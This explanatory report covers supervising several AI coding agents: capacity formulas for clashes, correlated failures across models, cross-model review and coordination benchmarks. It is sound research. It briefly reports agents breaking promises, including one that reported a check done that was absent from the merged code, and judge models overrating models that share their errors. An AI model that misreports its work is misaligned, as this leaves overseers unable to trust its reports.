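Coordination demand did not predict how many victims a person found. One participant had values of only 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, partly because they ignored some of the six robots. The calculation also assumed that all the time spent on one type of robot was coordination with the other type. The measure shows where a supervisor's time goes better than it shows how well the team is doing.

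Automated coordination also helped in a larger team. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien had pairs of people search a simulated building for victims with 24 robots. Half the pairs set the robots' routes by hand. For the other half, the robots planned their own routes and shared them with nearby robots, to avoid collisions and search different areas. The pairs whose robots planned their own routes found 15.9 victims on average. The pairs who set routes by hand found 12.3, and never gave a route to about four of their robots. Because the software took over both planning and coordination, it is unclear how much each contributed.

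### How effort grows with the size of the team

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis sort supervisory tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms.

- O(1): effort stays constant. The operator draws a search area on a map, and any number of robots divide it among themselves.
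- O(n): effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. The operator sets a route for each robot or checks each one's findings.
- O(>n): effort grows faster than the number of robots. The operator has to coordinate them, as in box pushing or a synchronised attack.

One person can supervise a very large team if the effort required stays constant as the team grows. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a field test in November 2021 in which one person controlled 174 air and ground vehicles by giving orders to groups. But according to Sycara and Lewis, designers have to build in the group's behaviour beforehand, so the operator can do little to change it during a mission.

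When effort is proportional to the number of robots, the operator can choose which robot to help first. Sycara and Lewis report that people recovered somewhat more stuck robots when the display directed them to the quickest repair than when it showed requests in order of arrival. This works because repairing one robot does not affect the others. Sycara and Lewis expected coordinating robots by hand to be extremely difficult even for small teams, and concentrated their research on the other two classes.

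A person supervising coding agents does all three kinds of work. Correcting a shared instruction file takes the same effort for three agents as for thirty. Reviewing code takes effort in proportion to the number of agents. One order can start many agents, but somebody still has to read what each one wrote, which keeps a software supervisor from handling as many agents as there were vehicles in the group of 174. When the agents' changes clash, effort can grow faster than the number of agents. The order of repairs then matters too, because code that calls an old interface may pass its tests until the change to that interface merges.

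### Counting clashes pair by pair

According to the fan-out equation, one supervisor can keep n agents busy if the time needed to serve them all (n × IT) is no longer than the activity time (AT). Clashes between agents add to the time the supervisor needs.

Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair clashes with probability q during that period, and the supervisor needs R minutes to sort out a clash, the condition becomes

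n × IT + [n(n − 1)/2] × q × R ≤ AT.

Take AT = 60, IT = 8, q = 0.2 and R = 10. These values are illustrative, and a real estimate of q would have to come from merge records. Without clashes, one person could supervise 60/8 = 7.5 agents. With them, the limit is 5:

| Agents | Minutes on individual agents | Minutes on clashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 12 | 44 |
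| 5 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| 7 | 56 | 42 | 98 |

Each new agent takes more of the supervisor's time than the one before, because it can clash with every agent already running. The first takes 8 minutes of the supervisor's hour, the fifth takes 16 and the seventh would take 20. A developer who finds two or three agents easy to manage may therefore underestimate the work of supervising six.

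Better agents and faster reviews also help less than the fan-out equation predicts:

| Change | Capacity without clashes | Capacity with clashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Agents work twice as long (AT = 120) | 15 | 8.0 |
| Reviews take half as long (IT = 4) | 15 | 6.4 |
| q or R falls by half | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| q or R falls by three quarters | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Even if reviews took no time at all, clashes alone would limit the supervisor to about eight agents.

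The figure of 8.0 for agents that work twice as long is probably too high, because longer tasks touch more code and work from an older copy of it. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) reports that at Uber, the chance of a change breaking the main version rose with the age of the copy it was based on, and was already 10–20% for copies between one and ten hours old. If doubling the activity time also doubled q, capacity would rise from 5 to only 6.4.

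### What each remedy changes

Dividing the work by file lowers q, because two agents cannot cause a textual conflict if each edits only the files it was given. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 would edit a file that another agent owned. In all five runs, it left that file alone and put its new work in a separate one. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simple scenario, and agents may stray more often when the boundaries are less obvious.

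Agents that edit separate files can still cause build or semantic conflicts. In another of Muku's tests, one agent replaced an invoice field that held dollars with one that held cents, while a second agent wrote code in a different file using the old field. Git merged the branches without reporting a conflict, but the result was wrong in all 15 runs. Warning the second agent that a teammate might be changing something made no difference. When a planner told the second agent exactly what the new field would be and merged the change to the field first, all 15 runs succeeded. Muku had listed by hand which files and interfaces each task used, and a supervisor who does the same spends time that the inequality does not count.

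If agents resolve their own conflicts, R falls because it counts only the supervisor's minutes, but the agents still have to do the repair work. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), merge rules that verified the result solved all 11 runs with edit conflicts, while simply merging everything solved none. The verified merges typically needed an extra round of work and about twice as many evaluations.

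*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which compares ways of combining finished work from parallel agents, reports less favourable results. On the tasks it classes as contradictory, using a model to reconcile the changes raised the success rate of open-weight models from 9% to 19%, while a single hand-off from one agent to another reached 60%. Reconciliation therefore recovered about one failure in nine. If agents settled the same share of clashes without help, the average R in the example would fall from 10 minutes to 8.9, and capacity would rise from 5 to 5.1.

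A coordinating agent can affect both q and R. In the agent teams that Anthropic documents, a lead session assigns tasks to the others and combines their results. CooperBench (2026) reports a pass rate of 61% for a structured team with a lead, compared with 51% for two agents that only shared git. The supervisor then has to check the lead's decisions, but that may take much less time than settling every clash.

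Isolation alone changes neither q nor R at the point of merging. A separate worktree can lengthen activity time, because it keeps one agent's half-finished edits from breaking another agent's tests. But if two agents rewrite the same function in separate worktrees, their changes still clash when the branches merge, and more work may need redoing because both agents have finished by then. Anthropic recommends worktrees when tasks touch the same files. Its agent teams do not give teammates separate worktrees, so for them it recommends assigning each teammate different files. Of these two recommendations, only assigning different files lowers q.

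Removing isolation does not solve the problem either. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system in which agents edit shared code live and software merges every keystroke automatically. No character-level conflicts needed manual repair, but a preliminary inspection of 60 runs put semantic conflicts at 5–10%.

### Where the inequality fails

The inequality compares averages, so, as with correlated failures, it does not show how bad the worst hours are. Clashes between different pairs are often not independent. Suppose that all five agents edit the same configuration file in one hour out of five and never clash otherwise. Each pair still clashes 20% of the time, and the average load is still 60 minutes, but the supervisor has 40 minutes of work in most hours and 140 in the hour when all ten pairs clash. If the pairs clashed independently, the load would exceed an hour more often, about 32% of the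 time, but nearly always by only 10 or 20 minutes.

Counting pairs can also exaggerate the work. Git merges one branch at a time, so the first of the five branches merges cleanly and each of the other four conflicts once with the combined version. If each of those four conflicts takes ten minutes to resolve, the bad hour's work takes 80 minutes. Muku simulated up to 32 agents rewriting one file and found n − 1 conflicts for n agents each time, so conflicts grew linearly with the number of agents.

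For small teams, the two ways of counting give similar answers. With independent pairs and q = 0.2, five agents produce an average of 2 clashing pairs and 1.6 conflicting merges. With 20 agents, the averages are 38 and 15. The pairwise formula therefore suits large teams only if a merge that conflicts with several earlier changes takes several times as long to fix.

Uber's records can be used to test the independence assumption. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues studied changes by human developers that touched the same logical parts of the company's mobile apps. With two such changes pending, the chance of a real conflict was 5%. If every pair had an independent 5% chance, the sixteenth change would conflict with at least one of the first fifteen 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The actual figure was 40%. One likely explanation is that some changes are much more prone to conflict than others,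 so several clashes involve the same change.

R also varies. Before one release of Uber's app for riders, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours narrowing down which ones were responsible. A textual conflict identifies the conflicting lines, but a semantic conflict may force the supervisor to search everything merged recently, which takes longer as the number of agents grows.

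The inequality also ignores the time that other agents' work spends waiting. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CI at Scale* that small changes in Uber's merge queue waited behind larger ones that conflicted with them. A finished branch in such a queue takes none of the supervisor's attention, but agents that start in the meantime work from code without its changes, which makes another clash more likely.

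## Experiments on whether using different models makes failures independent

Running agents on different base models might stop them from failing together, if the models make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes, and researchers are now repeating the experiment that tested this, using language models instead of programmers.

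### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

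Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and each of these common faults appeared at more than one university. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake made each of those four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

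Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were a classroom exercise with too little testing, that the task was too small, and that their own study at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They also cite a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used a method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics. That study rejected independence too.

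The NASA result seems to settle the narrow question of whether a vote among separately written programs is less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that it may be, and they left open whether such a vote is still worth having.

### The same wrong answers

Language models are much easier to compare, because hundreds of them have already answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from more than 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

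These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail on a question, not how often both fail. Matching errors matter to a developer who compares several agents' answers, because they look like confirmation, whereas a disagreement would reveal a problem.

When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, an average pair of models from different developers would agree on 60% of their shared errors, or about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some pairs agreed on nearly all their shared errors. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known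 connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but unrelated errors. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time if their errors were unrelated. If they agree 85% of the time, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises as models become more capable.

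Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so they probably overstate how similar the models are. A question may have one tempting wrong option that attracts anyone who does not know the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes much of this to such options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, which is how often other models agree on the same wrong answer to that question.

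Measurements from 2026 differ on how much using models from different developers reduces error correlation. *Hidden Clones* found a mean error correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across families among 17 models that answer questions about images. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the most capable models acting as judges, with a correlation of 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family.

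Averages over pairs can also hide cases where every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a group of 15 leading models all answered wrongly on about 3% of questions. The mean pairwise correlation was 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on another. A statistical model with a single hidden factor, fitted to those correlations, predicts far fewer such questions. To match the data, the correlation would have to be 0.88 on one set and 0.64 on the other. The gap remained when the group contained only one model per provider. Its exact size is uncertain because the estimates rest on 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other. Still, a supervisor who relies on pairwise correlations will probably underestimate the risk that all the models will fail together.

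### Programs written by language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, again tested for independent failures in software. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. They also discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had required an acceptance test. This removed 41% of the programs.

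If one program fails 4 tests out of 20 and another fails 5, they would share one failed test on average if their failures were independent (4 × 5 / 20). Nogueira and colleagues compared this expected overlap with the actual overlap for every pair of programs. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did.

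They then let three or five programs vote on each test and measured how much of the improvement that independence would have brought actually appeared:

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helps, but their failures are still not independent. With three programs, combining each of the twelve models with other models helped more than combining it with copies of itself. The best combination, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five.

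However, no mixture was more reliable than the best model on its own. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems by voting, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. These rates count only programs that had passed the basic tests, so they are higher than a developer would see in practice.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to see why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them made the same mistake. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall properties, such as the grid's size, instead of checking the layout. Comparing only the failed tests would have made the programs look more diverse than they were.

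The twelve models did not include the largest available. Contest problems are also small and precisely specified, which the researchers think favours independent failures, because real projects add ambiguous requirements that several models may misread in the same way. This is plausible, but larger projects also give agents more ways to fail separately, so failures there could be more or less correlated than these figures suggest.

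### Changing only the model

The comparisons so far mostly used models that differed in many ways at once. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, instead kept one agent fixed and changed the model behind another. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 missions, which were generated retail and finance tasks such as calculating an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary program code checked whether each agent had met its requirements, so no AI judge could introduce errors.

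Two agents worked on each mission, and the first handed its output to the second. The first always ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing had 6,000 missions.

| | Same model | Same vendor (Ministral) | Different vendor (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
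| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Joint failures, share of all missions | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Expected share if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Joint failures, share of missions with any failure | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Pairwise correlation (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Log odds ratio | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |

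When the agents shared a model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where either failed. Using different models reduced the log odds ratio for their failures from 6.66 to between 4.7 and 4.9. A failure by the first agent multiplied the second agent's odds of failure by about 780 if they shared a model, and by a little over 100 if the second ran on Gemma.

The practical gain was much smaller than those odds suggest. When the first agent failed, a second agent using the same model succeeded 8.0% of the time. Switching the second agent to Gemma raised that rate to 12.7%, a gain of less than five percentage points, while switching it to Ministral lowered the rate to 2.8%.

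Ministral looks more independent of Mistral Small than Gemma does when measured by ρ or by the share of failures that were joint. This is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and it would mean that choosing another vendor makes correlated failure worse. Ministral looks more independent because it is a weaker model. It failed on 51% of missions, including 757 that the first agent got right, and these extra failures lower the joint share without showing that the two models have different blind spots. The log odds ratio is not distorted in this way, and by that measure the difference between Ministral and Gemma was not statistically significant. Two smaller experiments with other arrangements of agents also showed no consistent vendor effect.

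Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise the log odds ratio only after seeing the reversal, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison between vendors. It does not affect the main finding, because the measure they had registered also fell significantly from the same-model pair to the different-vendor pair.

In one of the smaller experiments, three agents received each mission separately, and the system succeeded if at least two of them did. Only one agent's model changed between conditions, while the other two stayed on Mistral Small and served as a control. If harder missions or a change at the provider had caused the differences between conditions, the correlation between the two unchanged agents should have shifted as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared five measures across three pairs of conditions and found no significant shift in any of the 15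 comparisons. The change of model therefore probably caused the differences, although the control could not detect a disturbance that affected only the agent whose model changed.

This arrangement also avoids a weakness of the main experiment, in which an error by the first agent could make the second fail. The three agents never saw each other's work, yet two agents on the same model still had a log odds ratio of about 5.0. Replacing one of them with Gemma reduced it to about 3.2. Errors passed from the first agent to the second may have contributed to the main experiment's 6.66, but they cannot explain why agents with no contact failed together.

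It is unclear how far the figures apply to coding agents. The models were small, the missions were generated business tasks rather than software projects, and each replacement model also differed from Mistral Small in ability. One extra test used a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent. It failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent, running Mistral Small, failed on all 33 as well. This test cannot show whether failures are more or less correlated among strong models than among weak ones, because there were so few failures and the first agent's errors could have passed to the second.

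### How much shared difficulty could explain

Two unrelated models will fail together if the same missions are hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for human programmers. This alone could account for the association that remained between Mistral Small and Gemma. Suppose that each model fails on 96% of the hardest 35% of missions and on 5% of the rest. If their failures are otherwise independent, each will fail on 37% of missions and both will fail on 32%. In the experiment, each failed on 37–38% and both failed on 33%.

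These values are illustrative and were chosen to fit. But the missions came from six generators, so failures could easily have clustered in a few types of mission. Researchers could test this by running each model many times on the same missions and checking whether failures still coincide after accounting for how hard each mission is.

Two agents on the same model failed together more often than agents on different models. Difficulty that affects every model equally cannot explain this difference, which probably reflects weaknesses specific to Mistral Small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* provides a rough comparison of shared difficulty and model-specific weaknesses. The error correlation was 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, so about two-thirds of the correlation remained when the models differed.

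The shared errors that remain may come from false beliefs that models learned from similar training data, rather than from questions that are also hard for people. A knowledgeable supervisor could catch such errors immediately. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flags 5.5% of its questions as having possible errors in the key, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5%.

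Shared difficulty should matter less when agents work on different parts of a project, but weaknesses specific to one model still matter. If a model tends to mishandle time zones, every agent that runs on it may make that mistake in any task involving time zones. Using different models could then spread the supervisor's repairs more evenly, but these experiments gave all the models the same tasks, so they do not measure that benefit.

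### Reviewers with the author's blind spots

A supervisor who cannot read all the code may ask another agent to review it. The reviewer then faces the same problems that the first agent failed to solve, so it can miss the errors because the problems are hard for both agents or because the agents share weaknesses.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether other models had answered 8,707 hard questions correctly. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Since similar models may also be more accurate, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation between similarity and score was then 0.35 to 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the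 same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A judge model accepts a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

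*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find errors in a piece of work, which is closer to code review than just accepting or rejecting an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7%.

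That is a useful gain, but it may come from the other reviewer's ability rather than its independence. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because of problems with the records of the same-model reviews. Song excluded one same-model run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, and the remaining records do not include the model's original output.

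If the figures are taken at face value, ten pieces of work like these would contain 50 errors. About 29 would remain for the supervisor to find after two same-model reviews, and about 22 after a mixed pair. A supervisor who can check only part of the approved work should probably start with boundary conditions, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs shared even more of their failures on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

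### Prompts, temperature and roles

Varying the prompts given to one model is easier than using several models, but it helped little in the voting experiment by Nogueira and colleagues. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. Groups of three programs written with the same prompt style achieved 41% of the improvement that independent failures would bring, compared with 44% for groups with mixed styles. Using different programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, but few projects can have each agent write in a different language.

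Prompt wording can still cause shared errors by itself. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, some runs used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run tended to be wrong in the same direction. For six models, differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variation in errors. Varying the prompts might remove some of that variation, but most of the error would remain.

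Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Nogueira and colleagues set it to 0.6, high enough for one model to write different programs for the same problem, but voting among those programs achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. They did not compare temperatures. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the temperature and prompts did not make one model's output much more varied. A higher temperature may change how a model writes a program without correcting the underlying mistake.

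There is also no good evidence that starting a new session or taking on a new role makes a reviewer independent. Song compared reviews done in the session that produced the work with reviews done in a new session that saw only the finished result. The score, which combined the share of errors a review found with the share of its findings that were real, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one. The difference was not significant. In Song's earlier experiment, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms without finding more of the errors. In a small pilot that gave agents the roles of worker, verifier and director, the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and endorsed them.

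### When the second model is weaker

The models that fail most independently of a strong model are often weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading judges and open-weight judges, compared with 0.42 among leading judges from different providers. A developer who wants independence may therefore have to accept a less capable reviewer.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's work. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit a complete final program, either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of problems solved.

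| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by either model improved Codex's programs. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed programs and broke 5 working ones. Codex, reviewing its own work, repaired 21 and broke 6. So a reviewer that uses the same model as the author can still catch many mistakes.

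When Codex reviewed Claude's programs instead, it repaired 3 of the 10 that had failed but broke 13 of the 106 that had worked. In the harmful reviews that Xiang and colleagues inspected, the reviewer often discarded a sound solution and wrote a new one. Some of the damage may therefore come from the instruction to return a complete program. A reviewer that could only leave comments, or that had to run the tests before changing anything, would probably break fewer working programs.

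Claude alone solved more problems for less money than Codex with a review by Claude (91.4% at about $0.23 each, compared with 89.7% at about $0.44). The experiment covers only this pair of models on self-contained problems, and the results might be quite different for reviews of changes to a large codebase. Song also found no benefit from using a weaker model as the outside reviewer, since the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below Claude's reviews of its own work.

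Taking a vote among many models does not avoid the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

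## Experiments with agents editing the same codebase

Using different base models does not stop agents' edits from clashing. The earlier capacity example assumed values for q, the chance that two agents' changes clash, and R, the minutes a person needs to sort out each clash. Several research groups have given agents overlapping tasks in real codebases and counted how often the results work together. These experiments measure something close to q, but only for tasks that researchers chose for their overlap, and they provide very little evidence about R.

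### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task consists of two new features for the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each group of features that passed all the tests. But the features touch overlapping code, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict.

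Each agent works in its own container, sees only its own feature and can message the other agent at any time. An automatic procedure then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent attempts both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
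| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 5% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, Khatua and colleagues summarise this as a success rate of 25%, about half that of one agent.

Splitting the work should not make the coding harder, because each agent has only half as much to do, so most of the gap must come from combining the halves. In a more direct check in the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues found that the best models fail about half the time as a pair, even on tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone. The split does not make the tasks impossible, since pairs of human developers under the same constraints solved nine tasks out of ten, while agents solved three.

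A smaller test used 46 tasks from three groups of features and added more agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable because every feature has to work, and more agents means more features. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of success, as the two-agent result implies, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. If each pair of agents instead had an independent 68.6% chance of producing compatible work, the figures would be 32% and 10%. In this small sample, success fell faster than the per-agent calculation predicts but more slowly than the per-pair calculation does.

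### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. When Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool, merge conflicts became significantly more common for four of the five models, but no model's success rate changed significantly.

The way the changes were merged explains part of this. If an ordinary git merge did not produce working code, the procedure tried keeping both agents' lines, and then called a small model trained to fix trivial conflicts. With the ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the two repair steps, both figures were 27.9%. So for GPT-5, messages mainly prevented conflicts that the repair steps could have fixed.

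The remaining failures were disagreements about what the code should do. In one task, two agents extended a function that sorts items into groups in Jinja2, a library for generating web pages. One had to add an option controlling whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other had to add an option for reversing the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which of lines 1161 to 1230. The first agent correctly planned for the function to ignore capitalization by default. The second added both options to avoid a merge conflict, but reported the opposite default for the capitalization option. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. A sentence stating the default and asking the other agent to copy it would probably have prevented the failure.

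When the agents' first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when it did not. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific line numbers, an average of 32.6 compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. The researchers did not assign agents to plan early, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the lower conflict rate. Easier tasks are an unlikely explanation, because the difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels.

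To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- Expectation (42%): one agent clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it.
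- Communication (26%): the agents did not exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches the other preferred and never got an answer.

Fifty runs are too few to rank the three causes with confidence. But about three-quarters of the failures came from how an agent handled information or promises already exchanged, which a better messaging tool would not fix. Separate containers made this worse, because neither agent could check the other's code to see whether a promise had been kept.

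### Results for newer models

In May 2026 the project behind CooperBench reran the tasks with GPT-5.5, this time letting paired agents share their code through git. In another setup, one agent acted as lead, building its own feature and then combining it with the other agent's work.

| | One agent | Two agents sharing git | Lead and member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 56% | 51% | 62% |
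| Success, without disputed tasks | 66% | 59% | 74% |
| Median time | 3 min 50 s | 3 min 26 s | 4 min 6 s |

The pairs were now 5 percentage points behind a single agent, compared with 20 points for GPT-5. Better models may account for some of that, but access to each other's code probably mattered more. In a follow-up by CooperBench (2026) on a 50-task subset, pairs without shared code succeeded 27% of the time, a single agent 51%, and pairs with shared git 56%. Another run with shared git reached 50%, so differences of a few points on this subset mean little.

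Sharing git also created a new problem. In 32% of all pairs, the two agents submitted identical code after pulling in each other's changes, sometimes with one of the features missing. When pairs failed, the merged code usually would not run.

A second agent also didn't save much time. Pairs sharing git finished about 10% sooner than one agent, and the true saving is probably smaller because the single agent ran on busier machines. The version with a lead had a higher success rate but took longer than one agent, because the lead worked for about two more minutes after the other agent had finished.

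The second row of the table comes from *Relic* (2026), which checked the benchmark's tests against the task descriptions. It rejected 183 of the 652 tasks because their tests required something the description omitted or left unclear. For example, one description asked for support for two file formats, but the tests also required a third. Removing these tasks raised every success rate without changing their order.

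The same paper presents a system in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that software then enforces. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair working under enforced rules on 28. Enforcement thus eliminated the drop in success from splitting the work, although two extra successes are too few to show that the pair was better than one agent. The paper also compares its system with the GPT-5.5 team above, but that comparison is less reliable because the models differ and the system outperforms the team only after the disputed tasks are removed.

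A lead can combine two features only if it knows about both. On a large project, two developers may each start an agent without knowing about the other's. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tests this case with 155 pairs of requests. In 70 "complementary" pairs, the agents have to agree on an interface. In the other 85, called "contradictory", the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, although a joint solution exists. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of the complementary pairs and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents unaware of each other succeeded on 57% and 16%, even though each usually met its own request.

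Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference, and a messaging channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Unlike the agents in the Jinja2 example, these agents often discussed the right subject, such as their shared interface. But some read the messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Agents were still breaking commitments with a model released well after those in the original study.

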